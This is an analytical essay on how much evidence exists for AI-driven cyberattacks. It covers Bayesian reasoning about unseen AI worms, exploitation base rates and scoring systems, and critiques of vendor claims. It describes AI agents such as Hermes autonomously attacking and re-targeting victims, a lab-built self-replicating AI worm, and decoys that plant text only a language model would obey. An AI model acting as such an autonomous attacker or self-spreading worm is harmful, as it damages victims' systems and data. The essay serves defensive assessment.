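A company that runs a model for its customers can read an attacker's requests, but it may not know what happened on the victim's network. The victim, in turn, may not be able to identify the model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not which model the agent used or whether that model was hosted or downloaded. OpenAI answered those questions five days later by coming forward. A criminal running a downloaded model would have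 had no reason to do so.

The largest gap in the record is attackers' use of open-weight models. No developer holds a log of what attackers ask these models, so investigators depend on decoys and attackers' mistakes. Researchers at Cisco Talos have collected many records of prompts that AI programs left on users' machines. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* describes an attacker's server that held logs from Hermes, an open-source AI agent, alongside scripts aimed at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Zenity Labs set up decoy AI services and caught three operators hijacking them between March and May 2026, two of them to run autonomous attack-testing systems.

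These finds are useful because they can include failures that an attacker would never report. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* summarises an attack in which the AI agent Hermes, running on a DeepSeek model, failed against its first target and chose another by itself. When login controls blocked it, the attacker took over and went back to conventional methods. This is a single case, but it is direct evidence of an ordinary defence stopping an AI agent in the field. Most of the laboratory experiments did not test whether such defences could do so.

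Without logs or captured instructions, investigators have to infer AI involvement from an attack's speed, its persistence or the style of its code. All of these can mislead, because conventional scripts are also fast and persistent, and many people now write ordinary software with AI, so malware written in a model's style does not mean that a model ran the attack. The owner of a decoy server can plant text that only a language model would obey and time the response, but investigators cannot run that test on a victim's server after an attack. An attack that AI planned and a person carried out may leave no sign of the AI.

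The published reports are also selective. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical misuse, so they don't show that most AI-assisted attackers run teams of agents. Its study of 832 accounts suggests that most do something much more modest. Companies that publish such reports usually sell AI models, security services or both, and a striking case is good publicity for either, although the benefit is less clear when a company reports that its own product helped Russian spies.

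The reports also overlap. Anthropic's account study and its September report both cover December 2025 to March 2026, so some attackers may appear in both. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which many companies use to set priorities, includes some of the account study's results. Much of the evidence across the three reports comes from a single company's logs, so readers could easily mistake them for independent confirmations.

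The security company Sophos (2026) concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can directly show. This is very likely true of AI assistance in general, because a criminal who asks a downloaded model to fix a faulty script leaves nothing for the victim to find. It does not imply that AI worms are also spreading unnoticed, because a worm has to leave working copies of itself on other people's machines.

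## What can be inferred when an attack has not been seen?

No one has publicly confirmed an AI worm spreading between real computers. This lack of sightings is evidence against the danger, but its strength depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed and reported such a worm.

### How much silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks the record, that attackers are using a certain type of attack. Let d be the probability that somebody would have noticed and reported the attack by now if attackers were using it. Silence can come about in two ways. Either attackers are using the attack and nobody has reported it, which has probability p(1 − d), or they are not using it, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that the attack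 is in use despite the silence is the probability of unreported use divided by the total probability of silence:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that AI worms are in use. If d, the chance that worms in use would have been seen, is 80%, the lack of sightings should lower that estimate to about 8%. If d is 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for AI worms. The table shows results for a wider range of inputs.

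| Starting probability (p) | d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% | 7% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on probability and AI, argues in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib that the absence of an expected observation is always some evidence against its supposed cause. He says this evidence may be strong or very weak, depending on how likely the cause was to produce the observation.

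The absence of sightings also does little to settle a disagreement between people whose initial estimates differ widely. With d at 80%, someone who began at 60% should still see a 23% chance that the attack is in use, while someone who began at 5% should now put it at 1%. Bringing the more worried person below 5% would require d to be above 96%. Much of the disagreement about what the absence of sightings means is therefore about the starting probability, and the history of earlier attacks is a better guide to that.

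The formula leaves out false alarms, such as the headlines about PromptLock. The correction for them is small when no attack has been reported. If there were a 10% chance of a false report when nobody was using the attack, the 8% in the example would become 9%.

### What determines the chance of detection

For an AI attack to be reported publicly, someone has to notice it, work out that an AI was driving it, and publish the finding. If the chances of these three steps were 90%, 30% and 70%, again for illustration, d would be only 19%, even though victims noticed most attacks.

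A fast, destructive worm would be very hard to miss, because people notice when their files are locked. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, point out that WannaCry became one of the best-known attacks ever even though an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours. If the worm used AI, investigators would also have plenty of copies to examine and would probably find either a model or requests to one, as they did with PromptSteal. For this kind of worm d must be close to 100%, so the absence of reports is nearly conclusive evidence that no such outbreak has happened.

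The worm that Zhou and Freeman expect would be much less conspicuous. BNN Bloomberg reports that they compared it to a slime mould or a swarm of fruit flies. It would run on television boxes and kitchen appliances, which few owners inspect. The objection in Live Science about suspicious traffic concerned much larger models on monitored company networks. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly the size of a large video game, and hardly anyone monitors home network traffic.

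Even a slow worm becomes easier to find as it grows. If each infected device had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a public report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 1% with 100 infected devices and practically certain with 100,000. A worm that doubled every three days would grow from 100 to 100,000 devices in a month. The absence of public reports is therefore good evidence against a large AI worm but poor evidence against a small one, such as one that is new or whose operator limits its spread. Investigators did find Kimwolf, the huge network of hijacked devices on which Zhou and Freeman based their estimate.

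A targeted break-in can be even harder to recognise. If the agent runs on the attacker's own computer, the victim sees only logins and commands that a person could have typed. Investigators who find that the intruder used a stolen password may record an ordinary password theft and close the case. They would be right about how the intruder got in, but the case would never be counted as an AI attack. Laboratory prototypes are a poor guide to d here, because Guan and colleagues held back on concealment and a criminal would not.

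How much a lack of reports tells us also depends on which companies could have seen the attack. All the cases in Anthropic's September threat report involve the company's own Claude models. If a worm ran entirely on a downloaded model from another developer, Anthropic's logs would contain nothing about it, so its absence from those logs should not change anyone's estimate of whether such a worm exists. Other companies see different activity, but the weight of their combined silence depends on whether they would miss the same attacks. Suppose that three companies each have a 40% chance of spotting a certain attack. If their chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one would spot it, and silence from all three would reduce a 30% probability that the attack has happened to about 8%. If all three would miss the same attacks, their combined chance of spotting it is still 40%,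 and silence would reduce the probability only to 20%.

Reports of attacks also take time to publish. Anthropic's September report included cases from as far back as the previous December. A lack of published reports as of early December 2026 is therefore better evidence about the spring and summer than about November.

### "Not in use" and "will not be used"

The discussion so far concerns whether attackers are using an attack now. People often predict that an attack will not be used because it has not been seen, which further assumes that whatever has kept attackers from using it will continue to do so.

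An attack that has not been seen can still appear within months, as happened in 2017. In April, a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and attackers used them in WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. Someone who searched the public record in March for worms built on those exploits would have correctly found none, but that result would not have helped them predict the attack in May.

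Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to such worms is developing "elite exploits", which spread without any action by the user, let the attacker run commands with high privileges, and work against widely used software. They think many people would be willing to release a worm if they could. Individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005, until better security made it much harder. If that explanation is right, the lull since then reflects a lack of ability and could end soon after AI provides it. But if criminals have avoided worms because theft and extortion pay better, the lull could continue even after a large improvement in AI. The lull alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A long period in which attackers clearly had the ability but did not use it would be much more informative.

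The Toronto paper, published in June, showed attackers that an AI worm was feasible, but the researchers withheld the harness. Six months without an observed attack would therefore be some evidence that attackers are unwilling to use such a worm only if other people had built an equivalent harness in the meantime, and nobody knows whether they have.

A forecast can be higher than the estimate for the present. Take the 8% from the earlier example as the chance that attackers are already using AI worms. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the necessary ability spreads during the next year and, if it does, a 30% chance that somebody uses it within that year. That adds about 11 percentage points (0.92 × 0.4 × 0.3), for a total of about 19%. These numbers are invented too, but someone who held them could be fairly confident that attackers are not using AI worms today and still have good reason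 to prepare for them.

### Why warnings accumulate

A warning about the future has another weakness if no observation could show it to be wrong. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that much security advice has this problem. One successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but nothing can refute the claim that it is insecure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley wrote that the claim that an event will occur is "verifiable, but cannot be falsified" unless someone specifies a time interval.

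Herley then extends the argument to defensive measures. To say that a measure is necessary for security is to say that every system that will never be breached has it. A counterexample would be a system that lacks the measure and will never be breached. Nobody can observe that a system will never be breached, so nobody can produce the counterexample. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by this reasoning his experience does not refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary.

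No test of limited length can refute Nicolas Papernot's statement that defending against an AI worm takes "a perfectly secure system." Some flawed machines survived the Toronto runs, which shows that not every imperfect machine falls within seven days, but those machines might still have fallen eventually.

Weaker claims about unseen attacks are also hard to disprove. If someone says only that an attack can happen, no observation can prove them wrong. If they say that a measure improves security, without calling it necessary, one could compare people who use it with people who don't, but finding no difference would not prove them wrong either. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may be ignoring a weakness because they have an easier way in, which is quite possibly the case with AI worms. And if an attack hits one user in a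 million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit.

As a result, Herley argues, defensive measures only accumulate. A new attack, or just speculation about one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation justifies removing one. For example, people are told to choose a different password for every account, but remembering 100 random passwords of moderate strength would mean memorizing as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. He also cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most. A security team that reads about a new AI demonstration every month has the same problem, because each demonstration is a reason to add a measure and a year without attacks is never accepted as a reason to remove it.

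### Replies to Herley

Evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. If a short password had a 20% chance of being guessed each year, it would have only a 3.5% chance of lasting fifteen years. If it did last that long, most people would conclude that the 20% estimate was too high. Herley himself calls probabilistic methods very useful in practice, provided that they assume realistic limits on what attackers know and can afford. But years without an attack count against a warning only if the person giving it commits to a rate, because "it will happen sooner or later" is compatible with any number of such years.

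His argument also has less force against laboratory demonstrations than against the advice people draw from them. He dismisses "a bad outcome can occur" as empty when it means only that nothing rules the outcome out. The Toronto team's claim had more content, because their worm could have failed on the test network, and earlier evaluations of small models gave some reason to expect it would. Nobody can test the further inference from "a program did this on our network" to "no organisation is safe without a new kind of defence".

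Herley accepts that an untestable warning may still be correct, and waiting for proof can be harmful. He worries less about one-time measures than about those that take effort every day, because a mistaken daily measure wastes effort indefinitely. This distinction seems sensible for AI warnings too. A company can close an unnecessary open port in response to a fairly speculative threat, but it should have better evidence before asking every employee to follow a new daily procedure.

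A warning that prevents an attack can also look like a false one. If device makers secured their products because of Zhou and Freeman's post, and no worm appeared, critics would say the researchers had been wrong. Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect to happen if owners and manufacturers do nothing.

Unfalsifiable claims are a practical problem because people cannot correct a mistake they have no way of discovering. This is true whether or not such claims count as scientific. Herley declines to take a side on that question, and Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

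### Making a warning testable

As a partial solution, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference would refute the claim. The conditions have to be definite. If a warning applies only to "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its defenders can explain away any period without attacks by saying the attackers were not motivated enough.

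Zhou and Freeman came close to meeting this standard. They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they improve at the historical rate. In January 2027, anyone with their replication test can give it to the best model of 30 billion parameters or fewer. If the model fails, results on other tests can show whether small models improved more slowly than expected or the forecast was wrong. Their next sentence, that small self-copying systems "may be possible soon after", has no date, so no result could contradict it. They could also have specified a pass mark and a margin of error. BNN Bloomberg reports that they called their estimate rough because they had based it on one type of gadget and one past botnet. It is therefore unclear how late the ability could arrive before the forecast counted as a miss.

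The GovAI survey used a more exact threshold, so a study could settle whether it has been met. The survey asked when such a study would find that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop elite exploits. The median expert said 2031, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2029. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, although they did not consider the threshold met at the time of writing, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public.

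Both forecasts are about capability. A forecast that attackers will use something is harder to test, because a lack of reports can refute it only if d is high. "Criminals will be using an AI worm by the end of 2027" has a deadline, but a small worm that nobody noticed would make it true. The GovAI survey avoided this problem by asking about a worm attack that causes at least $10 billion in damage during 2026. Investigators might disagree about the exact cost of such an attack, but they would not overlook it. However, the absence of such a large attack is no evidence about smaller worms.

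One year without an attack is weak evidence against a forecast that gave the attack a modest probability. Someone who puts the annual chance of a $10 billion worm at 10% expects no such worm in nine years out of ten. If the same person made 30 independent forecasts of 10%, and those probabilities were accurate, there would be about a 4% chance that none of the events happened. After 30 such misses, it would be reasonable to stop trusting their warnings.

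## How often does a demonstrated attack become a real one?

The history of earlier attacks can supply a starting probability for an attack that nobody has seen yet. The best records concern software vulnerabilities, because each published flaw has a public identifier, called a CVE, and several organisations track which flaws attackers use. Estimates of the share of published flaws that attackers use range from about 1% to 6%, and much of that range comes from different definitions of exploitation.

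### The share of flaws that attackers use

The higher estimates come from intrusion-detection devices that companies such as Fortinet run around the world. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counted a flaw as exploited if such devices recorded any attempt to use it, even if the attempt failed or the target did not have the flaw. A program that tries an old exploit on every address it can find would therefore count. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* uses similar data.

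The lower estimates come from catalogues of flaws that have reportedly been exploited in real attacks. *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) used the security company VulnCheck's catalogue to track flaws with 2025 identifiers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) combined that catalogue with the one kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

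| Source | Flaws examined | What counted as exploitation | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | 192,035, published by the end of 2022 | Any attempt recorded by sensors, July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% |
| Cyentia | 237,687 | Any attempt recorded by sensors over several years | About 6% |
| Condon and colleagues | 40,085 with 2025 identifiers | Reported attacks by the end of 2025 | 1.1% |
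| Mosk | About 103,000, published January 2024 to March 2026 | Reported attacks by late October 2026 | 1.6% |

Part of the difference is time, since a flaw published in December 2025 had only a few weeks to enter the 2025 count. The definition of exploitation probably matters more. In December 2022, sensors detected attempts to exploit nearly 8,000 flaws, and Jacobs and colleagues found that CISA's catalogue contained only 5.9% of them. A rate of 6% is therefore roughly the chance that someone tries to use a flaw, and a rate of 1% or 2% is the chance that someone documents a real attack.

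A given flaw is far less likely to be used against any one company than to be exploited somewhere. Cyentia found that half of the exploited flaws were each seen in attacks on no more than 0.02% of organisations.

### How much a public demonstration adds

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, followed 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 for a year each. Attackers exploited 3.7% of all the flaws, 16.5% of the 2,212 with published proof-of-concept code, and 37.1% of the 283 whose exploits were part of an attack toolkit. By subtraction, they exploited about 2.4% of the flaws without published code, about one-seventh the rate for flaws with it.

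The code did not cause all of that difference, because researchers are more likely to write code for flaws in popular products, which attackers also prefer. Attackers exploited 21.2% of the Microsoft flaws in the sample. After the team allowed for the vendor, the type of flaw and other features, the odds of exploitation were still about 4.5 times as high for flaws with published code. That would raise a 2.4% chance to about 10%.

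Even so, about 60% of the exploited flaws had no published proof of concept in the database the team used. A lack of public code makes an attack less likely, but it is a poor reason to ignore a flaw.

The 16.5% figure is probably too high for today. From 2016 to 2018, 9% of flaws had published code. According to Condon and colleagues, 26% of 2025's flaws had public code or exploit details by the end of that year. Attackers had used 422 of the year's flaws, so they had used at most 4% of those with code or details. The 2025 data's shorter follow-up and stricter definition of exploitation explain some of the drop from 16.5%.

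Fake exploits have also made public code a weaker sign of danger, and its existence means little until someone has run it. Condon and colleagues describe a growing number of AI-written programs that look like exploits but don't work. One had 321 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its key functions only wrote messages to a log. The first supposed exploit for React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software, did not trigger the flaw. Working exploits soon followed, and VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded more than 26,000 attempts to use them within about two months.

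### How scoring systems grade a demonstration

Security teams already use scales that treat a proof of concept as weaker evidence of danger than an attack. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Version 4 adjusts the score for "exploit maturity", which has three levels. "Unreported" means there is no known public exploit code and there are no known attacks. "Proof-of-concept" means code is public but there are no known attacks. "Attacked" means someone has reported attacks, or a toolkit makes them easy. The default is "attacked".

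SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, recommends how urgently to act instead of giving a score. Its exploitation levels are none, public proof of concept, and active. A toolkit exploit with no known attacks counts as "attacked" in CVSS but only as a public proof of concept in SSVC. Attackers used 37.1% of such flaws within a year, which suggests that CVSS overstates the likelihood of attack and SSVC understates it.

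EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A model recalculates it daily from the flaw's age, the vendor, public exploit code, online mentions and other data. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS does not account for a system owner's defences or the damage an attack would do.

Despite those limits, EPSS can save a great deal of work. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the flaws exploited in December 2022, but required repairing 58% of all published flaws. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to repair would have achieved the same coverage with 7% of published flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version for 15 June 2026 that was 23% better than its predecessor at ranking exploited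 flaws above the rest.

None of these systems can grade an AI worm properly. EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE identifier, and a worm that generates its own attacks has none. The known flaws that such a worm uses may already have the highest grade, as the flaw that WannaCry exploited does. Under the CVSS levels, the Toronto worm itself would count as "unreported" because Guan and colleagues withheld the code, so that grade would not be evidence against the experiment.

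### Why most demonstrations stay unused

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), by Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams, presents an economic model in which attackers put off developing new exploits while their existing ones are still profitable, because developing an exploit has a large fixed cost. The model predicts that attackers who target large numbers of machines will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and take up new ones slowly. The researchers found these patterns in data on two million attack signatures.

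A much simpler version shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that an attacker's old exploit earns r a week, a new one would earn s, and developing the new one costs F. The number of weeks before the switch pays for itself is

F / (s − r)

With invented figures of $2,000 for r, $2,500 for s and $40,000 for F, the attacker would need 80 weeks to recover the cost. If owners repaired the old flaw on most machines and r fell to $500, the attacker would need only 20. A demonstrated attack can therefore go unused for years and then become attractive because defenders have fixed a different flaw.

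Attackers keep using old methods. Cyentia reports that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. But some criminals invest in new exploits and keep them private. Condon and colleagues found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered because criminals were already exploiting them, and a third still had no public exploit in January 2026.

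Also, not every attacker is motivated by money. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) questions the assumption that attackers have complete information and choose rationally, and gives the example of activists who time an attack to get the most media coverage. An activist might release an AI worm because its novelty would attract coverage.

### EternalBlue and Spectre

The Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue and other exploits on 14 April 2017, and attackers were using EternalBlue within weeks. WannaCry began to spread 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya followed on 27 June. Microsoft had fixed the Windows file-sharing flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March, a month before the leak.

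The leak gave attackers a finished elite exploit, and many owners had not installed the fix. Halstead and Righetti call the leak an "unusual natural experiment" because it suddenly removed the main obstacle to building a worm. In the formula above, F fell almost to zero while s was very high.

Spectre had at least as much publicity, but there is little or no public record of criminals using it. Researchers announced it in January 2018, with example code. It exploits the way processors guess which instructions will come next, and can let one program read another's data. Most modern processors were vulnerable. In 2021, working Spectre exploits turned up on VirusTotal, but they apparently came from a commercial toolkit for security testing.

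To use Spectre, an attacker must already be running code on the machine, and gains only a slow way to read its memory. Most criminals who have got that far have easier ways to steal data. Spectre also leaves hardly any trace in ordinary logs, so a spy agency could have used it unnoticed. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that criminals don't use it on a large scale, but weaker evidence that nobody has ever used it.

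An AI worm would offer an attacker control of many machines, as EternalBlue did. But attackers would still have a lot of work to do, as they did with Spectre, at least while the Toronto harness remains private. If someone leaked that harness or published an equally good one, EternalBlue would become the closer comparison.

### Choosing what to compare an AI worm with

The rates above range from about 1% for all flaws in a recent year to 37% for flaws with an exploit in a toolkit, so someone can make an AI worm look unlikely or quite likely by choosing which rate to compare it with.

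All of these rates also concern individual flaws, whereas an AI worm is a method that could use many. If a method works on 100 flaws and attackers have an independent 1% chance of using it on each, the chance that they use it on at least one is 63%. But the decisions may not be independent. If attackers reject the whole method because the harness is too expensive, they won't use it on any of the flaws.

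A better comparison would start from a list of published attack methods and measure the share that attackers later adopted. Someone would have to compile the list without knowing which methods had succeeded, because people remember EternalBlue more readily than the many demonstrations that attackers never used. The datasets on individual flaws are not enough to calculate that share.

The figures for published code are also a poor match for a demonstration whose makers withhold the code. The 2.4% rate for flaws without published code is a closer match, but many of those flaws were never demonstrated at all, and learning that an attack works can encourage others to build it from scratch. The right figure may well be between the two rates.

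The best reason to think that future rates will be higher than past ones is that AI could make attacks cheaper. If it reduced the cost of the new exploit in the earlier example from $40,000 to $4,000, the attacker would recover the money in eight weeks instead of 80. Attackers could then start using demonstrated attacks, including old ones, that had been too expensive to copy.

Project Glasswing provides some early evidence on what happens when AI increases the number of known flaws and exploits. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026, giving a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk found that these companies' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese companies, which could not use the model. Compared with other large companies outside China, the number of their flaws with public exploit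 code rose by about two-thirds, in line with their disclosures. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws in that half-year.

These results fit the work-averse model, since attackers who already had enough exploits did not use more when more became available. But Mosk says the counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in attacks. Because the attackers had no access to Mythos, the study tested what happens when defenders publish more flaws. It is much weaker evidence about what attackers would do if a similar model made it easier for them to develop their own exploits.

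### Whether attacks are coming sooner

Cyentia found that half of the flaws that attackers exploit are first attacked within about 139 days of publication. Several security companies report that the delay has since shortened, but they measure different things. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average delay, which is negative when attacks begin before a patch is available. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* gives a different average, calculated by the security company Flashpoint. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows how soon flaws enter CISA's catalogue.

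| Whose figure | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Help Net Security | Mean time to exploit, relative to the patch | 63 days in 2018; −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |
| Flashpoint, in TechRadar | Average time to exploit | 745 days in 2018 | 44 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Median time to listing by CISA | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| VulnCheck, in Garrity | Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |

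The average of −7 days does not show that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists, although Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets it that way. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number did not rise steadily.

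VulnCheck's median delay fell by a third, from 120 days to 80, but this could be chance. In 2025, 26% of the newly exploited flaws had a delay of between 32 and 365 days. If those delays were evenly spread, only about 3% of all cases would fall in any 40-day stretch of that range, so a shift of roughly three cases in a hundred could move the median by 40 days. Random variation could easily produce a shift of that size among the 495 cases in the first half of 2026.

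VulnCheck's figures show no lasting increase in the speed of the fastest attacks. The share of newly exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in that half-year within 31 days, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% over the previous six months.

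Recorded exploitation dates are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the exploitation dates of 3,756 flaws to their sources and found that 2,401 were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw. One data collector had also recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting that error reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Rapid7's figure measures the delay before CISA lists a flaw, so it would fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers were no faster.

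Rapid7 (2026) reported that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 38% of the incidents it handled in the first quarter of 2026, more than by any other method. It attributed the shift toward this method partly to AI, but the percentage doesn't show whether AI helped the attackers.

Given the timing, AI is also unlikely to explain most of the earlier decline. Google's average fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024 and by only six more in 2025. According to Halstead and Righetti, leading models were still weak at developing exploits in the second half of 2025.

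It is too early to say whether the delay between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation changed in 2026. Mosk could not estimate a change because attackers had begun exploiting only five of the Glasswing companies' newly disclosed flaws in the 90 days after disclosure. AI probably helped criminals create the exploit that Google found in May, but one case cannot show that the average delay has changed. A better test would compare memory errors, which AI finds especially easily, with other types of flaw. If the delay became shorter for memory errors after capable models became available, but stayed the same for other flaws, that would be good evidence that AI was the cause.

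## What should a threat claim have to show before it is believed?

Base rates give a reader a starting estimate for a new threat, which the evidence for a particular claim should then raise or lower. How much evidence to ask for depends on which of the four claims someone is making.

### What each claim needs

A capability claim should come with the test conditions. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had written working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, compared with twice for Claude Opus 4.6. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that each model made 250 attempts, which makes Mythos Preview's success rate 72%. But the test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier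 that limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the browser. Carlini and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and a reader who missed it would overestimate how often the model could take over somebody's computer.

A threat claim should also count the cost of failed runs. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues give both figures, but a headline with only the first would make the search look hundreds of times cheaper than it was. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars.

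Somebody has to confirm each success without relying on the AI's own account. Garrity (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, checked five findings from the AI model Mythos and accepted only one as a vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

An outside group should then repeat the experiment, because researchers can unintentionally fit a system to their own test. Nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the Firefox result, according to Help Net Security, and other groups cannot rerun the Toronto worm while its code stays private. Endorsements are a poor substitute for replication, because reviewing a paper about a model does not test the model. jericho.blog's *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026) points out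 that a Cloud Security Alliance paper on Mythos listed 73 reviewers for 28 pages.

A usability claim needs all of this from defended targets. Ordinary security controls removed about seven in ten of the agents' successes in CyberPersistBench, so a success rate from an undefended network can be several times too high. The claim also needs a comparison with skilled people and existing tools, or readers may credit a new model with something older ones could already do. Anthropic's own figures suggest that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, though by much less than the Firefox result implies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) flatly denies that it is better, but in a standard test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, roughly twice as many as each of two older Claude models. Its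 advantage in turning flaws into exploits was far larger.

For a use claim, an investigator has to define what counts as using AI and show that every attack in the total meets that definition. People would have discovered the mistake about PromptLock sooner if more of them had asked for evidence of a victim. A harm claim needs a count of losses and an estimate of what the same attackers would have done without AI. Without that estimate, a reader might blame AI for all of ShinyHunters' 2026 thefts.

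Readers should also know who profits if people believe any of these claims. One working paper from 2025 fell short on the definition, the evidence and the comparison, and two of its four authors worked for a company with a product to sell.

### The 80% ransomware figure

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and two co-authors wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Siegel and Zeijlemaker worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the co-authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software for estimating cyber risk.

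The team had records of 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. They classified groups rather than individual attacks, so they counted every attack by any group they thought used AI. The totals for the eight groups in their table add up to 2,272. The percentage is therefore those eight groups' share of all recorded attacks, and it would be the same if AI had played no part in any of the attacks.

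The share also depends heavily on a few classifications. LockBit accounts for 815 attacks, and reclassifying it alone would lower the share to 52%. For LockBit and three other groups, the only source in the table is a CISA advisory. None of the CISA advisories that the paper cites mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) reported in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. Reclassifying all four groups would lower the share to 20%. The source for Akira, with 314 attacks, is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to" launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. Reclassifying Akira as well would lower the share to 9%.

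The paper also called WannaCry and NotPetya "AI-powered", although both used a fixed set of exploits and spread in 2017, years before criminals could have used a model like Claude.

The paper is dated 10 April 2025, and the figure circulated for months without much challenge. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The criticism came at the end of October. Kevin Beaumont, who soon also questioned Anthropic's espionage report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said he monitored many of the groups and the claim about them was untrue, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also noted that the paper described Emotet, malware gone for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, who found the kill switch that stopped WannaCry, said he had laughed at the title and even more at the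 methodology.

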